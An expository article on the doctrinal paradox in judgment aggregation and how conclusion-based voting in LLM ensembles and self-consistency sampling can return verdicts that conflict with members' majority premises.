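# Conclusion-based voting in LLM ensembles and multi-agent debate

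## Voting on a verdict and voting on its reasons

In conclusion-based voting, the members of a group vote only on the final question, not on the reasons behind their answers. Courts, committees and expert panels often decide this way, and so do many systems built from language models. Legal theorists noticed a problem with this method in the 1980s. Each premise needed for a "yes" may have majority support even though most members answer "no".

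A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that could come next. To produce an answer, it picks a fragment according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The picking usually involves chance, so the same model can answer the same question differently on different runs. The answer from one run is called a sampled answer. Developers often have the model write out intermediate steps before its final answer, and this written reasoning is called the trace.

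One sampled answer may contain a mistake that another avoids, so developers combine several samples from one model, or the answers of several models, into a single answer. The collection is called an ensemble, and each model or sample in it is a member. This practice reflects an old belief that a panel generally decides better than one person, which Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, traces to Rousseau and Condorcet. Kornhauser and Sager (1986), in *Unpacking the Court*, defend a version of this belief for judges, on fairly optimistic assumptions about how often a single judge gets a case right. It is easy to check whether two members gave the same number, but their reasoning traces may run to pages and hardly ever match, so the simplest ensembles count the answers and ignore the traces.

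### The three-judge case

Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law makes the defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract (P) and the defendant's conduct breached it (Q). P and Q are the premises, the answer on liability is the verdict, and the law that joins them is the connecting rule. All three judges accept the rule. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, take the example from Kornhauser and Sager's *The One and the Many* (1993), and it has become the standard one. The profile, meaning the full list of everyone's judgments, looks like this:

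| | P: valid contract? | Q: breach? | Verdict: liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's verdict follows logically from that judge's own view of the premises. Only the bottom row breaks the connecting rule, and no judge holds that combination of views.

*The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* (List, 2006) defines two ways the court can turn these opinions into a ruling. Under conclusion-based voting, the group takes a majority vote on the verdict and makes no group judgment on the premises. Under premise-based voting, it takes a majority vote on each premise and then uses the connecting rule to derive the verdict from the results. If the court votes on the verdict, it finds the defendant not liable by two votes to one. If it votes on the premises, the same opinions lead to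 a finding of liability, because majorities of two to one hold that the contract was valid and that the defendant breached it.

A split occurs when a group's verdict conflicts with the verdict implied by its majority judgments on the premises. Three samples from a language model could produce a split, as three judges can. If two of the samples end with "not liable", a system that counts final answers returns "not liable", whatever the traces contain about the contract and the breach.

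### When the two votes disagree

Each premise has a majority behind it, but the majorities consist of different people. Judges 1 and 2 believe there was a contract, judges 1 and 3 believe there was a breach, and only judge 1 believes both. List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, states the exact condition for a group of any size. Let *n* be the number of members, *a* the number who accept both premises, *b* the number who accept only P, and *c* the number who accept only Q. Majority voting on every proposition gives an inconsistent result if and only if

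- *a* + *b* > *n*/2 (more than half accept P),
- *a* + *c* > *n*/2 (more than half accept Q), and
- *a* < *n*/2 (fewer than half accept both).

For the three judges, the left-hand sides are 2, 2 and 1, and the threshold is 1.5. The condition assumes that every member accepts the connecting rule and reaches the verdict their own premises imply, which real members may not do. List replies that leaving such people out makes inconsistent group results less likely, so the assumption does not exaggerate the problem.

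Both premises can win by fairly comfortable majorities even when the verdict loses. Suppose that, of eleven members, five accept both premises, three accept only P and three accept only Q. Each premise wins by eight votes to three, but the verdict loses by six to five. This kind of split cannot occur if more than three quarters of the group accept P and more than three quarters accept Q. Every member who votes against the verdict must reject at least one premise, so fewer than half can vote against it. A split is also impossible if everyone accepts Q, because each member's verdict then matches their judgment on P. For a split to occur, some members must reject only P and others must reject only Q.

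Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, uses the contract rule's logical form to explain why majority voting can break it while respecting so many other rules. The contract rule amounts to three prohibitions. Nobody may accept liability and reject P, accept liability and reject Q, or accept P and Q and reject liability. The first two each involve a pair of judgments, and majority voting cannot violate a prohibition on a pair if every voter is consistent. In a group with an odd number of members, any two majorities share at least one person, so if a majority held each judgment in the pair, someone would hold both. The third prohibition involves three judgments, and three majorities need not have anyone in common. Here the majorities are judges 1 and 2, judges 1 and 3, and judges 2 and 3, so no judge belongs to all three.

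Grandi proves in general that majority voting is safe exactly when the constraints on members' judgments reduce to conditions that each involve at most two propositions. The same analysis covers Condorcet's paradox of 1785, in which a majority prefers A to B and a majority prefers B to C, yet a majority prefers C to A. Here the connecting rule is that preferences must be transitive (whoever ranks A over B and B over C must rank A over C). Grandi writes the three voters' rankings as yes-or-no answers, and the resulting table matches the judges' table entry for entry.

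### Alternative grounds and longer lists of premises

Both premises must hold in the contract case, whereas either premise was enough in Kornhauser and Sager's original 1986 example. In that example, a convicted defendant argues on appeal that the trial court admitted a coerced confession and that the jury selection was improper.

| | Coerced confession? | Improper jury selection? | Verdict: reverse the conviction? |
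|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

Two judges out of three would reverse, yet neither ground for reversal has a majority. If the court votes on the grounds, the conviction stands. Kornhauser and Sager find that result unfair, because judges A and B would each have reversed if sitting alone. They also see something in its favor, since a court that agrees on its grounds can more easily treat similar cases similarly. List's condition applies to this disjunctive version with acceptance and rejection swapped: more than half reject P, more than half reject Q, and fewer than half reject both. The same split could easily arise in an ensemble asked whether a computer program contains a bug, if two members answer "yes" but each points to a line that the other considers correct.

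A third premise can make the conflict total. List and Pettit imagine workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do so if and only if the danger is serious, the device would work and the loss of pay is bearable.

| | Serious danger? | Effective device? | Bearable loss? | Verdict: give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
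| Worker 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worker 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

All three workers vote against the sacrifice, but it still passes under premise-based voting. This cannot happen with two premises. If nobody accepted both P and Q, their supporters would be two groups with no members in common, and two such groups cannot both be majorities.

In the workers' case, voting on the reasons produces a decision that no one supports, so it is not necessarily the more careful method. Something similar can happen when any one of several reasons would be enough to justify a decision. In one of List's examples, three legislators all want to protect a natural habitat, one for scientific reasons, one for religious reasons and one for economic reasons. Each reason loses by two votes to one, so a premise-based vote would leave the habitat unprotected.

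A premise can be a step of inference as well as a plain fact. List also describes a panel of three experts on global warming. One premise is that emissions exceed a certain threshold, and the other is that emissions above the threshold would cause significant warming. One expert accepts both premises, another accepts only the first, and the third accepts only the second. Each premise has majority support, but a majority denies that significant warming will occur. Members of an ensemble can likewise disagree about a step of inference while agreeing about everything else.

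### From a court problem to an impossibility theorem

Grandi finds earlier versions of the puzzle in work by Vacca (1922) and Guilbaud (1952), but the modern literature starts with Kornhauser and Sager. They named it the doctrinal paradox, after the legal doctrine that supplies the connecting rule. In their 1993 article, they argued that neither way of counting is always better, and proposed that judges who meet the paradox should discuss it and hold a "metavote" on which method will govern the case. Pettit (2001), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, extended the problem from courts to any group that tries to base its judgments on reasons. He preferred the name "discursive dilemma" because the problem does not depend on legal doctrine and, strictly speaking, is a hard choice and not a paradox. Mongin points out that the subject changed along with the name. Lawyers had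 worried about two procedures that give different rulings, while Pettit drew attention to the contradiction among the propositions the group accepts: the contract was valid, the defendant breached it, anyone who breaches a valid contract is liable, and this defendant is not liable.

List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the difficulty extends beyond majority voting. They showed that no procedure for turning members' judgments on P, Q, "P and Q" and the denial of "P and Q" into group judgments on those propositions can meet all of the following conditions. The procedure must work for every profile of rational individual judgments (universal domain), give no member special weight (anonymity), and produce the same group judgment on any two propositions that have the same supporters (systematicity). The group's judgments must also be complete and consistent and include whatever follows from them.

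The judges' profile shows why for a group of three. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that the group must treat any two propositions with equally many supporters in the same way. P, Q and the denial of "P and Q" each have two supporters (judges 2 and 3 accept the denial), so the group must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", because it has not accepted the denial. But "P and Q" implies P, which the group has not accepted. This argument holds regardless of how many votes are needed for acceptance.

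A group can avoid inconsistency only by giving up another desirable property. Premise-based voting gives up systematicity, because it settles some propositions by vote and others by deduction. Letting a chairperson's opinion always prevail gives up anonymity. Endorsing only what members unanimously accept gives up completeness, because it leaves many questions open.

The remaining option is to rule out the profiles that produce inconsistent majority judgments. List and Pettit show that majority voting is consistent for an odd number of members if they can stand in a line such that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. The majority's judgments are then those of the person in the middle, who is consistent. The three judges cannot form such a line because each would have to stand at one of its two ends. Judge 3 alone rejects the contract, judge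 2 alone rejects the breach, and judge 1 alone accepts liability.

Systematicity is the most debatable of the conditions, and later theorems replace it with independence, a weaker condition under which the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition. According to Mongin's survey, when a set of propositions is as closely connected as those in the contract case, only a dictatorship satisfies independence, respects unanimous judgments and always yields complete and consistent results.

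### A verdict without reasons

Conclusion-based voting avoids the theorem because the group votes on only one proposition, so its majority judgments cannot conflict. The group therefore has no judgment on the premises. A court that counts only verdicts has found neither that there was a valid contract nor that there was none. The two "yes" entries in the bottom row of the judges' table are an observer's tally of individual opinions and are not part of the ruling. Counting verdicts does not settle the philosophical question of whether the group nevertheless believes something about the contract.

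A group sometimes loses nothing by voting on a conclusion without its reasons. In *The Many as One* (Kornhauser and Sager, 2004), three friends choose between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia wants the bistro and Lisa wants the rib restaurant, each because she thinks its food is better. Jane agrees with Lisa about the food but wants the bistro because she cares only about convenience and it is around the corner. If the friends voted on which criterion matters, they would choose food quality, and if they then voted on which food is better, they would choose the ribs, although two of the three want to eat at the bistro. Kornhauser and Sager think the friends should obviously go to the bistro. The friends are expressing preferences, and each has the final say over her own. A judgment, however, is right or wrong by a standard outside the person who makes it, and two people whose judgments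 conflict cannot both be right.

Most questions that developers put to ensembles, such as whether a proof is valid or a contract was breached, call for judgments in this sense. A system that counts final answers may still show its user one member's trace as if it explained the winning verdict. In the contract case, that trace would have to come from judge 2, who denies the breach, or judge 3, who denies that there was a contract. Either way, the user would read a reason that two of the three members reject.

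## What counts as a split in an LLM ensemble

To tell whether an ensemble's verdict conflicts with its members' reasons, an observer needs a fixed list of premises, a connecting rule, every member's judgment on every premise, and the ensemble's verdict. Liu and Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, define such a conflict formally. They write the connecting rule as a function *f* that turns any list of yes-or-no answers on the premises into a verdict. If *M*₁, ..., *M*ₚ are the majority judgments on the *p* premises and *V* is the group's verdict, there is a split if and only if

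*V* ≠ *f*(*M*₁, ..., *M*ₚ).

In the contract case, *f* gives "liable" only when both answers are "yes". Since *f* can be any function of this kind, the definition also covers rules that require only one ground, or two out of three.

Liu and Xia calculate each member's verdict from that member's premises, so their members are always consistent. A language model writes its verdict separately and may write one that does not follow from its premises, so an ensemble's profile must also include the stated verdicts. *V* is whatever answer the system returns, whether it comes from a vote or from another model that reads the members' answers. The definition does not depend on whether *V* is correct, so an ensemble can be right or wrong with or without a split.

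### Silence, missing premises and disputed rules

A trace may never mention one of the premises. This is especially likely when both premises must hold, because a member who finds no valid contract has no need to discuss the breach. Suppose three traces read as follows:

| | P: valid contract? | Q: breach? | Verdict: liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trace 2 | Not mentioned | No | No |
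| Trace 3 | No | Not mentioned | No |

If the observer counts silence as rejection, both premises lose by two votes to one and there is no split. If the observer leaves out the silent traces, each premise has one vote for and one against. If the observer asks the silent members and both say "yes", the votes match the three-judge profile, which is a split. The observer cannot tell from the traces alone which description is right.

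Real traces leave out even decisive steps. *Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that breaks traces into steps and counts how many traces state each one. When asked whether a tax statute covered the relationship between Alice and Bob, eight of twelve traces wrongly answered that it did not. The step behind this answer, that Bob is Alice's uncle, appeared in only three traces. Its absence from the other traces that gave this answer does not mean they rejected it.

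Members may also break a problem down differently. On a physics question in the same study, four traces calculated a probability from the inner product of two vectors and four others used a ratio of squared lengths, and both methods gave one third. A trace that uses one method contains no judgment on the intermediate results of the other, so there are no premise majorities for the verdict to contradict. An observer could still ask every member about a list of premises, but any split would then concern the members' views on those premises, which may not be the reasons behind anyone's verdict.

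The connecting rule may itself be in dispute. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, handle this by treating the rule as one more item on which members give a judgment. Suppose the members disagree about whether liability requires both conditions or just one:

| | P | Q | Conditions needed | Verdict: liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | No | One | Yes |
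| Member 2 | Yes | No | Both | No |
| Member 3 | No | No | One | No |
| Majority | Yes | No | One | No |

Each member's verdict follows from that member's own premises and rule. Majorities judge that P holds and that one condition is enough, which together imply liability, but the verdict vote goes against liability, so this is a split. An observer who assumed that both conditions were necessary would have found no split and recorded member 1 as inconsistent.

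Sometimes no rule determines which verdict follows from the grading criteria, so no verdict can conflict with them. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, describe two answers to a question about getting to a university campus. One names two ways to travel and mentions the cost, while the other recommends a single option in at most twelve words. Each meets two of the four criteria, and either can win by 0.70 to 0.30, depending on how the criteria are weighted.

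Pan and colleagues gave six models the exact result for two answers on each criterion and told them to declare no winner when criteria conflicted. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the models still named a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 such cases. When a model made the same choice after the researchers swapped the two answers, it had always chosen the answer ahead on more criteria, a method the instructions ruled out. With reasoning switched on, models broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments. But better reasoning cannot establish how to weigh conflicting criteria when the instructions don't say, and an observer who adds a weighting may find splits that the original question did not contain.

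With more than two possible answers, the winner may have a plurality (more votes than any other answer) but not a majority. Suppose the correct option is A if P and Q both hold, B if only P holds, C if only Q holds and D if neither does. Of seven members, two choose A, three choose B and two choose C, each consistently with its own judgments about P and Q. P has five supporters and Q has four, so the majority judgments on the premises imply A, but B wins the vote. This is a split under the definition. It could not occur here if B had a majority, because the same majority would accept P and reject Q.

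Dietrich and List distinguish two ways of extending plurality voting to several questions at once. One takes the most common answer to each question separately, which gives the inconsistent combination P, Q and B. The other takes the most common complete set of answers, which gives P, B and not Q. This set is consistent but overrides the four members who accept Q.

Numerical answers can conflict in a similar way. In another of Dietrich and List's examples, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, number of workers and GDP, which is the product of the first two. The median estimates of 106,000 euros per worker and 26 million workers imply a GDP of 2,756 billion euros, but the median GDP estimate is 2,900 billion.

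### Three look-alikes and a tie

The following invented profiles all use the contract rule. The first three are not splits, and the fourth meets the definition only because of how the system broke a tie. Each member's cell gives its answers on P, Q and liability, in that order.

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Majority on P, Q | Ensemble's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong majority | yes, yes, yes | no, yes, no | no, yes, no | – | no, yes | no |
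| Agreement for different reasons | no, yes, no | yes, no, no | no, no, no | – | no, no | no |
| Member inconsistency | yes, yes, no | yes, yes, yes | yes, yes, yes | – | yes, yes | yes |
| Tie broken at random | yes, yes, yes | yes, yes, yes | yes, no, no | no, yes, no | yes, yes | no (by lot) |

A correct minority is not evidence of a split. In the first row, suppose the contract was valid and the defendant breached it. Member 1 is then right, and the majority is wrong about both the contract and the verdict, so a vote on the premises would give the same wrong answer. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses the term "confabulation consensus" for cases in which many models reach the same wrong answer by similar reasoning.

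Members agree for different reasons when they give the same verdict but base it on different or incompatible premises. In the table, member 1 rejects only the contract, member 2 rejects only the breach, and member 3 rejects both. A majority rejects each premise, which is consistent with the unanimous verdict.

When any one ground is enough for a "yes", this kind of agreement can also be a disjunctive split. Suppose a program is faulty if line 12 or line 40 contains a bug. Member 1 blames line 12, member 2 blames line 40 and member 3 finds no bug. If members 1 and 2 each consider the other's line correct, there is a split, because the majority verdict is "faulty" even though, for each line, two of the three members find no bug. But member 1 may have stopped reading after finding the first bug. If it would agree that line 40 is also wrong, a majority blames line 40 and there is no split, even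 though the two members' traces cite different lines.

Agreement on a "yes" is a disjunctive split only if each ground is rejected by a majority. Not mentioning a ground doesn't count as rejecting it. A unanimous "yes" from an odd number of consistent members can be a split if there are three grounds, as in List's example of the legislators, but not if there are only two.

Some researchers look for agreement based on different reasons by measuring how similar the reasoning traces are. In *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) had five differently prompted copies of a model decide whether to remove online posts. They classed a case as "divergent agreement" if the decisions mostly matched but the average similarity of the traces was low. Human annotators disagreed least about these posts, which fits Wawer and Chudziak's view that independent reasons make a decision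 more robust. But they also call their similarity score a coarse proxy, and it cannot show whether one member would reject another's reasons. Two traces can rest on the same premises even if almost every sentence differs, and two closely matching traces can contradict each other because of a single "not".

In the third row, member 1 accepts both premises but denies liability. This is one member's mistake, and it does not change the ensemble's verdict, which still matches the premise majorities.

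In the last row, each premise wins by three votes to one, but the verdict vote is tied at two each. If the system breaks the tie at random, the result contradicts the premise majorities only if it draws "not liable". Liu and Xia's definition fixes in advance how to break each tie, so even two members who disagree about everything can produce a paradox. If ties count as "yes" on the premises and "no" on the verdict, the pair accepts P and Q but denies liability. A count of splits should record such cases separately, since they reflect the tie-breaking method and not the members' judgments. Ties are not especially rare. In Parulekar and colleagues' experiments, the vote was tied on 13.5% of questions with four traces and on 5.4% with twelve.

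### Consistent members and inconsistent members

A split can come entirely from how the votes are counted, as in the three-judge case, where every member is consistent. It can also arise because some members' verdicts do not follow from their own premises.

Suppose all three members write that the contract was valid and that the defendant breached it, but conclude "not liable", perhaps because each made the same mistake in the last line. This is a split, because the premises they unanimously accept imply liability. The way the votes are counted does not explain it. If every member is consistent, a split with a unanimous verdict requires at least three premises, as in the workers' case.

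The direction of the conflict can also show that it comes from an inconsistent member. *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) points out that, when both premises are necessary and every member is consistent, a "yes" from the verdict vote guarantees a "yes" from the premise vote. Consistent members who vote "liable" also accept both the contract and the breach, so if a majority votes "liable" while a majority denies the breach, at least one member is inconsistent. When either premise is enough, the same reasoning applies with "yes" and "no" exchanged.

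A more general test is to replace each member's stated verdict with the one that follows from that member's premises, and recount. A conflict that disappears depended on members being inconsistent, while one that remains would have arisen even if they had been consistent. In the unanimous example, all three verdicts change to "liable" and the conflict disappears. In the three-judge case, no verdict changes, so the conflict remains.

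Inconsistent members can also hide a split. If judge 2 denied the breach but still voted "liable", the verdict vote would be two to one for liability, matching the premise majorities. Recalculating judge 2's verdict would restore the split.

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) examined models that judged whether code met its requirements and explained their verdicts. A separate evaluator model found that some explanations contradicted the verdicts. For GPT-4o, contradictory or unclear explanations became more common on all three sets of problems when the prompt also asked the model to fix the code.

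### Asking every member the same questions

The more controlled way to count splits is to fix the premises and the rule in advance, ask every member the same closed questions, and count how many members gave each combination of answers. *The doctrinal paradox* (2018) notes that these counts are enough to detect a split. With two premises, four counts are needed if every member's verdict follows from its answers on the premises, and eight if some verdicts may not.

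When the members are samples from one model, each member is a single run. Follow-up questions to a member must therefore continue the conversation containing that run's trace. A fresh run is a different member, and combining answers from several runs could produce an inconsistency that no single run contained.

The wording of a question can change a model's answer. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models about legal texts in several ways. For example, one question was "What kind of clause is this?", with the options "valid" and "void", and another was "Is this clause valid?", with the options "yes" and "no". In English, the yes-or-no form increased the number of answers equivalent to the second option (here, "void" or "no") by between 31% and 203%, depending on the model. Four of the five models also said "no" more often when asked whether they disagreed,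 although "no" then meant the opposite. Braun found no consistent pattern in German or Polish. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports results in line with the English finding.

A bias toward "no" would hide some splits and create others. In the three-judge profile, changing judge 2's "yes" on the contract to "no" removes the majority for P, and the split disappears. Suppose instead that two of three members say a program is faulty because of line 12. If the wording leads one of them to answer "no" about that line but keep the same verdict, a disjunctive split appears. Asking each question neutrally and in both directions would expose answers that depend on the wording.

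The order of the questions also matters. A member can adjust its verdict to fit the answers it has already given to the premise questions, or choose premises to support a verdict it has already given. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, had models judge whether answers met a list of criteria. In seven of eight settings, explanations written after the judgment supported it more consistently than explanations written before it. An observer who asks for the verdict first may therefore find fewer inconsistent members, but the premises that members report may be justifications they found afterwards.

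Zhang and colleagues also compared asking about each criterion separately with asking about all of them at once. A small model output "true" more often when given the whole list, especially for criteria in the early and middle parts. A larger model's answers changed much less. Extra "true" answers on the premises can create an apparent split under the contract rule.

In *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, Kang (2026) recommends asking questions in both orders and swapping the labels that stand for "yes" and "no". In a pilot test, Kang also found that a small model forced to choose between two labels put nearly all its probability on one answer for 17 of 18 question pairs. Repeated samples from such a model would almost always agree on a premise, so forced answers could hide disagreement that would appear in free traces.

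The answer options given to the models matter too. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested panels of three models that checked factual claims. When "conflicting evidence" was not an option, all three models took a side in 71% of the conflicting cases in one dataset and 66% in another. Even with that option, the panel wrongly took a side in 27 cases in the first dataset. In 13 of these, one model had reported the conflict but was outvoted. Similarly, if models can't answer "undecided" when asked about a premise, their guesses may be counted as judgments.

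### Extracting premises from traces

The alternative is to let members reason freely and extract their premises afterwards. This avoids suggesting premises to them, but another program must identify the claims in each trace and determine which are the same. In Parulekar and colleagues' system, one model breaks each trace into steps. A second program groups steps with similar wording, and a model then checks whether the grouped steps express the same claim.

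Each stage can introduce errors. Human raters judged 64% of a sample of extracted steps to be fully supported by the original trace, 32% partly supported and 3% unsupported. They agreed with 83% of the system's decisions to merge two steps and 98% of its decisions to keep them apart. Merging two different claims combines their supporters and can create a false majority, while failing to merge two versions of the same claim splits its supporters and can hide a real one. On one logic question, seven traces concluded "uncertain" and five concluded "true". The system merged four of the "true" conclusions but only three of the "uncertain" ones, because those were worded so differently.

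The observer must also work out the verdict that the premise majorities imply, because it may not appear in most of the traces. *Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017) notes that only a minority of the members in the standard paradox infer the conclusion from the premises that the majority accepts. In the three-judge case only judge 1 does, and in the workers' case nobody does.

Even an accurate extraction shows only what the members wrote. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) reviews evidence that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, and may justify an answer it had already chosen. A count based on the extraction can therefore show that the verdict conflicts with the stated premises, but not what caused the members' verdicts.

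Using a model to check the traces adds some randomness. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), a model judged whether pieces of reasoning contained false premises. When the researchers repeated the check on 200 cases, 16 of the labels changed. In an ensemble of three, one changed label can reverse a two-to-one majority, create a split, or remove one.

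## Self-consistency: majority voting over sampled answers

Self-consistency builds an ensemble out of a single language model by sampling it several times and taking a vote. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced it as a replacement for greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next word fragment and so produces only one trace. The method has three steps:

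1. Prompt the model to reason before it answers. Wang and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt, eight of them for arithmetic questions.
2. Sample several outputs at a temperature above zero. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each fragment, and at zero the model falls back to greedy decoding. Wang and colleagues used temperatures of 0.5 to 0.7 and drew 40 outputs per question.
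3. Extract the final answer from each output and return the most frequent one. A short program finds the answer by looking for the words "The answer is".

Each output is a pair (*r*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ), where *r*ᵢ is the trace and *a*ᵢ the final answer. In one of their examples, the trace works out that a woman has nine eggs left to sell at $2 each, and the answer is 18. With *m* outputs, the ensemble returns

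*â* = arg maxₐ Σᵢ 1(*a*ᵢ = *a*), with *i* running from 1 to *m*.

The term 1(*a*ᵢ = *a*) equals 1 if output *i* ends in answer *a* and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of votes for *a*. The formula does not include the trace *r*ᵢ. Wang and colleagues describe this as "marginalizing out" the reasoning. The probability that the model gives answer *a* is the total probability of the traces that end in *a*, and the share of votes for *a* estimates that total. Two traces that reach "no" for opposite reasons count equally as votes for "no".

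"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" proposes voting on final answers alone, because a hard problem often has several routes to its correct answer, while faulty reasoning is expected to lead to many different wrong answers. In line with this expectation, self-consistency raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

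### How the vote can split

Self-consistency is conclusion-based voting whenever the final answer is the verdict, because replacing every reasoning trace with a different one that ends in the same answer would not change the result of the vote.

When a "yes" requires two premises, a majority of samples can accept each premise while a majority answers "no". This can happen if the model sometimes accepts both premises, sometimes only the first and sometimes only the second. If these patterns have probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*, three consistent samples reproduce the three-judge profile, in some order, with probability 6*abc*, which is above zero whenever the model produces all three patterns. Nothing in the algorithm prevents this, but how often real models produce all three is an empirical question.

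Suppose a simplified tax rule lets a woman deduct the cost of her home office if and only if she uses the room solely for work (P) and the room is her main place of business (Q). A developer samples eleven traces:

| Number of traces | P: solely for work? | Q: main place of business? | Verdict: deductible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | No | Yes | No |
| Vote of all 11 | Yes, 7 to 4 | Yes, 7 to 4 | No, 8 to 3 |

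Self-consistency returns "no", although a majority of the traces accept each of the two conditions for a "yes". No single trace could remove this conflict by changing its judgments, since each condition would keep at least six votes and "yes" would still lose.

The result also looks more reliable than it is. The answer won eight of eleven votes (73%), and developers often treat a high vote share as a sign that the answer is right. But those eight votes came from two groups of four that contradict each other on both conditions.

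### Why more samples need not help

Larger samples remove splits that arise by chance, but not those that reflect the model's own probabilities. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that as the number of samples grows, the vote converges on the model's most probable answer, whether or not it is correct. This follows from the law of large numbers, since each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability.

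Convergence can be quick. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a bound for *K* independent samples. If the model has *m* possible answers and the most probable one leads the runner-up by γ, the vote returns the most probable answer with probability at least

1 − (*m* − 1)*e*^(−*K*γ²/2).

Suppose the model's probabilities match the eleven traces, so that "no" has probability 8/11 and "yes" has 3/11. Then γ is 5/11, and a vote over 40 samples returns "no" at least 98% of the time.

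The judgments on P and Q converge in the same way. List assumed that every member draws a set of judgments independently from the same probabilities. He proved that, as members are added, the chance of a split approaches 1 if P and Q each have a probability above one half but their conjunction has a probability below one half. The chance approaches 0 if any of these inequalities is reversed. His assumption is a simplification for courts and committees, but it holds almost exactly for repeated samples from one model with a fixed prompt.

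In the tax example, P and Q each have a probability of 7/11, and their conjunction has a probability of 3/11. Eleven new samples would split about 60% of the time, and 101 samples more than 99%. If a model accepted both conditions in 55% of its traces, small samples would sometimes split, but large ones rarely would.

Bay and Yearick also tested voting on real samples, with 256 answers from a small Llama model to each of 500 competition mathematics problems. The vote's accuracy levelled off at 45% by about the 64th sample, although the correct answer appeared at least once for 88% of the problems. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) likewise notes that voting amplifies errors when correct solutions are in the minority. Neither work looks at premises, but both describe votes that settle on the model's most common answer.

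### Two studies of votes on hard questions

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often voting lowers accuracy. Bahuguna tested two small models from different families, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The study drew 64 samples per question and compared the expected accuracy of one sample with that of a vote over all 64. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because voting helped a lot on a smaller number of questions.

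The cause is the convergence described above. If a model picks the correct option 30% of the time and one wrong option 45% of the time, a vote over many samples will almost never be right. Similarly, in the tax example, a single trace has a 27% chance of answering "yes", the verdict that the premises support, but a large ensemble hardly ever does.

But a harmful vote can occur without a split, and Bahuguna recorded no judgments on premises, so the study doesn't show how many of the harmful votes were splits. Llama's accuracy was also barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so Qwen's result is more informative. For stronger models, Bahuguna cites tests of GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions. The models answered about nine in ten correctly, but 60% of their errors were highly consistent across rewordings of the question.

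Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two sizes of Qwen3 model with reasoning mode on and off. When the mode is on, the model writes a long trace before it answers. Each model answered every problem in five benchmarks eight times in each mode. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match for both models on all five benchmarks. On one set of mathematics problems, the larger model's chance of a match rose from 30% to 49%, and the number of distinct answers fell from 542 to 334. The pattern held when Althoubi kept only the problems that both modes got wrong at least twice.

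If the premises become more uniform along with the answers, splits should become rarer, because a split among consistent traces requires disagreement about the premises. If only the answers become more uniform, the vote may hide more disagreement than before. Althoubi compared final answers and not premises, so the data fit both possibilities. The measure is also uninformative for yes-or-no questions, where any two wrong answers match by definition. If "yes" is the correct answer in the tax example, all eight "no" answers match even though their reasons conflict.

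Averaged over the ten comparisons, fewer than half the samples were correct on 36.9% of problems with reasoning off and 13.6% with reasoning on. Ties aside, a vote can return a wrong verdict only on these problems, so reasoning reduces the number of problems on which a split can have a wrong verdict. It does not similarly limit splits in which the verdict is right but the premise majorities are wrong.

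### Samples as judges and traces as reasons

Eleven samples from one model can be counted as eleven judgments, because the definition of a split doesn't require independence. The samples do share the model's blind spots, and Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* that correlated samples can turn extra votes into a confident shared error. Once the question is fixed, however, the samples behave almost like independent draws. Bay and Yearick compared success rates on the same problems across five separate runs and estimated a correlation of just 0.0007. They contrast this with a panel of nine different models, whose errors had an average correlation of about 0.39, making the nine worth roughly two independent votes.

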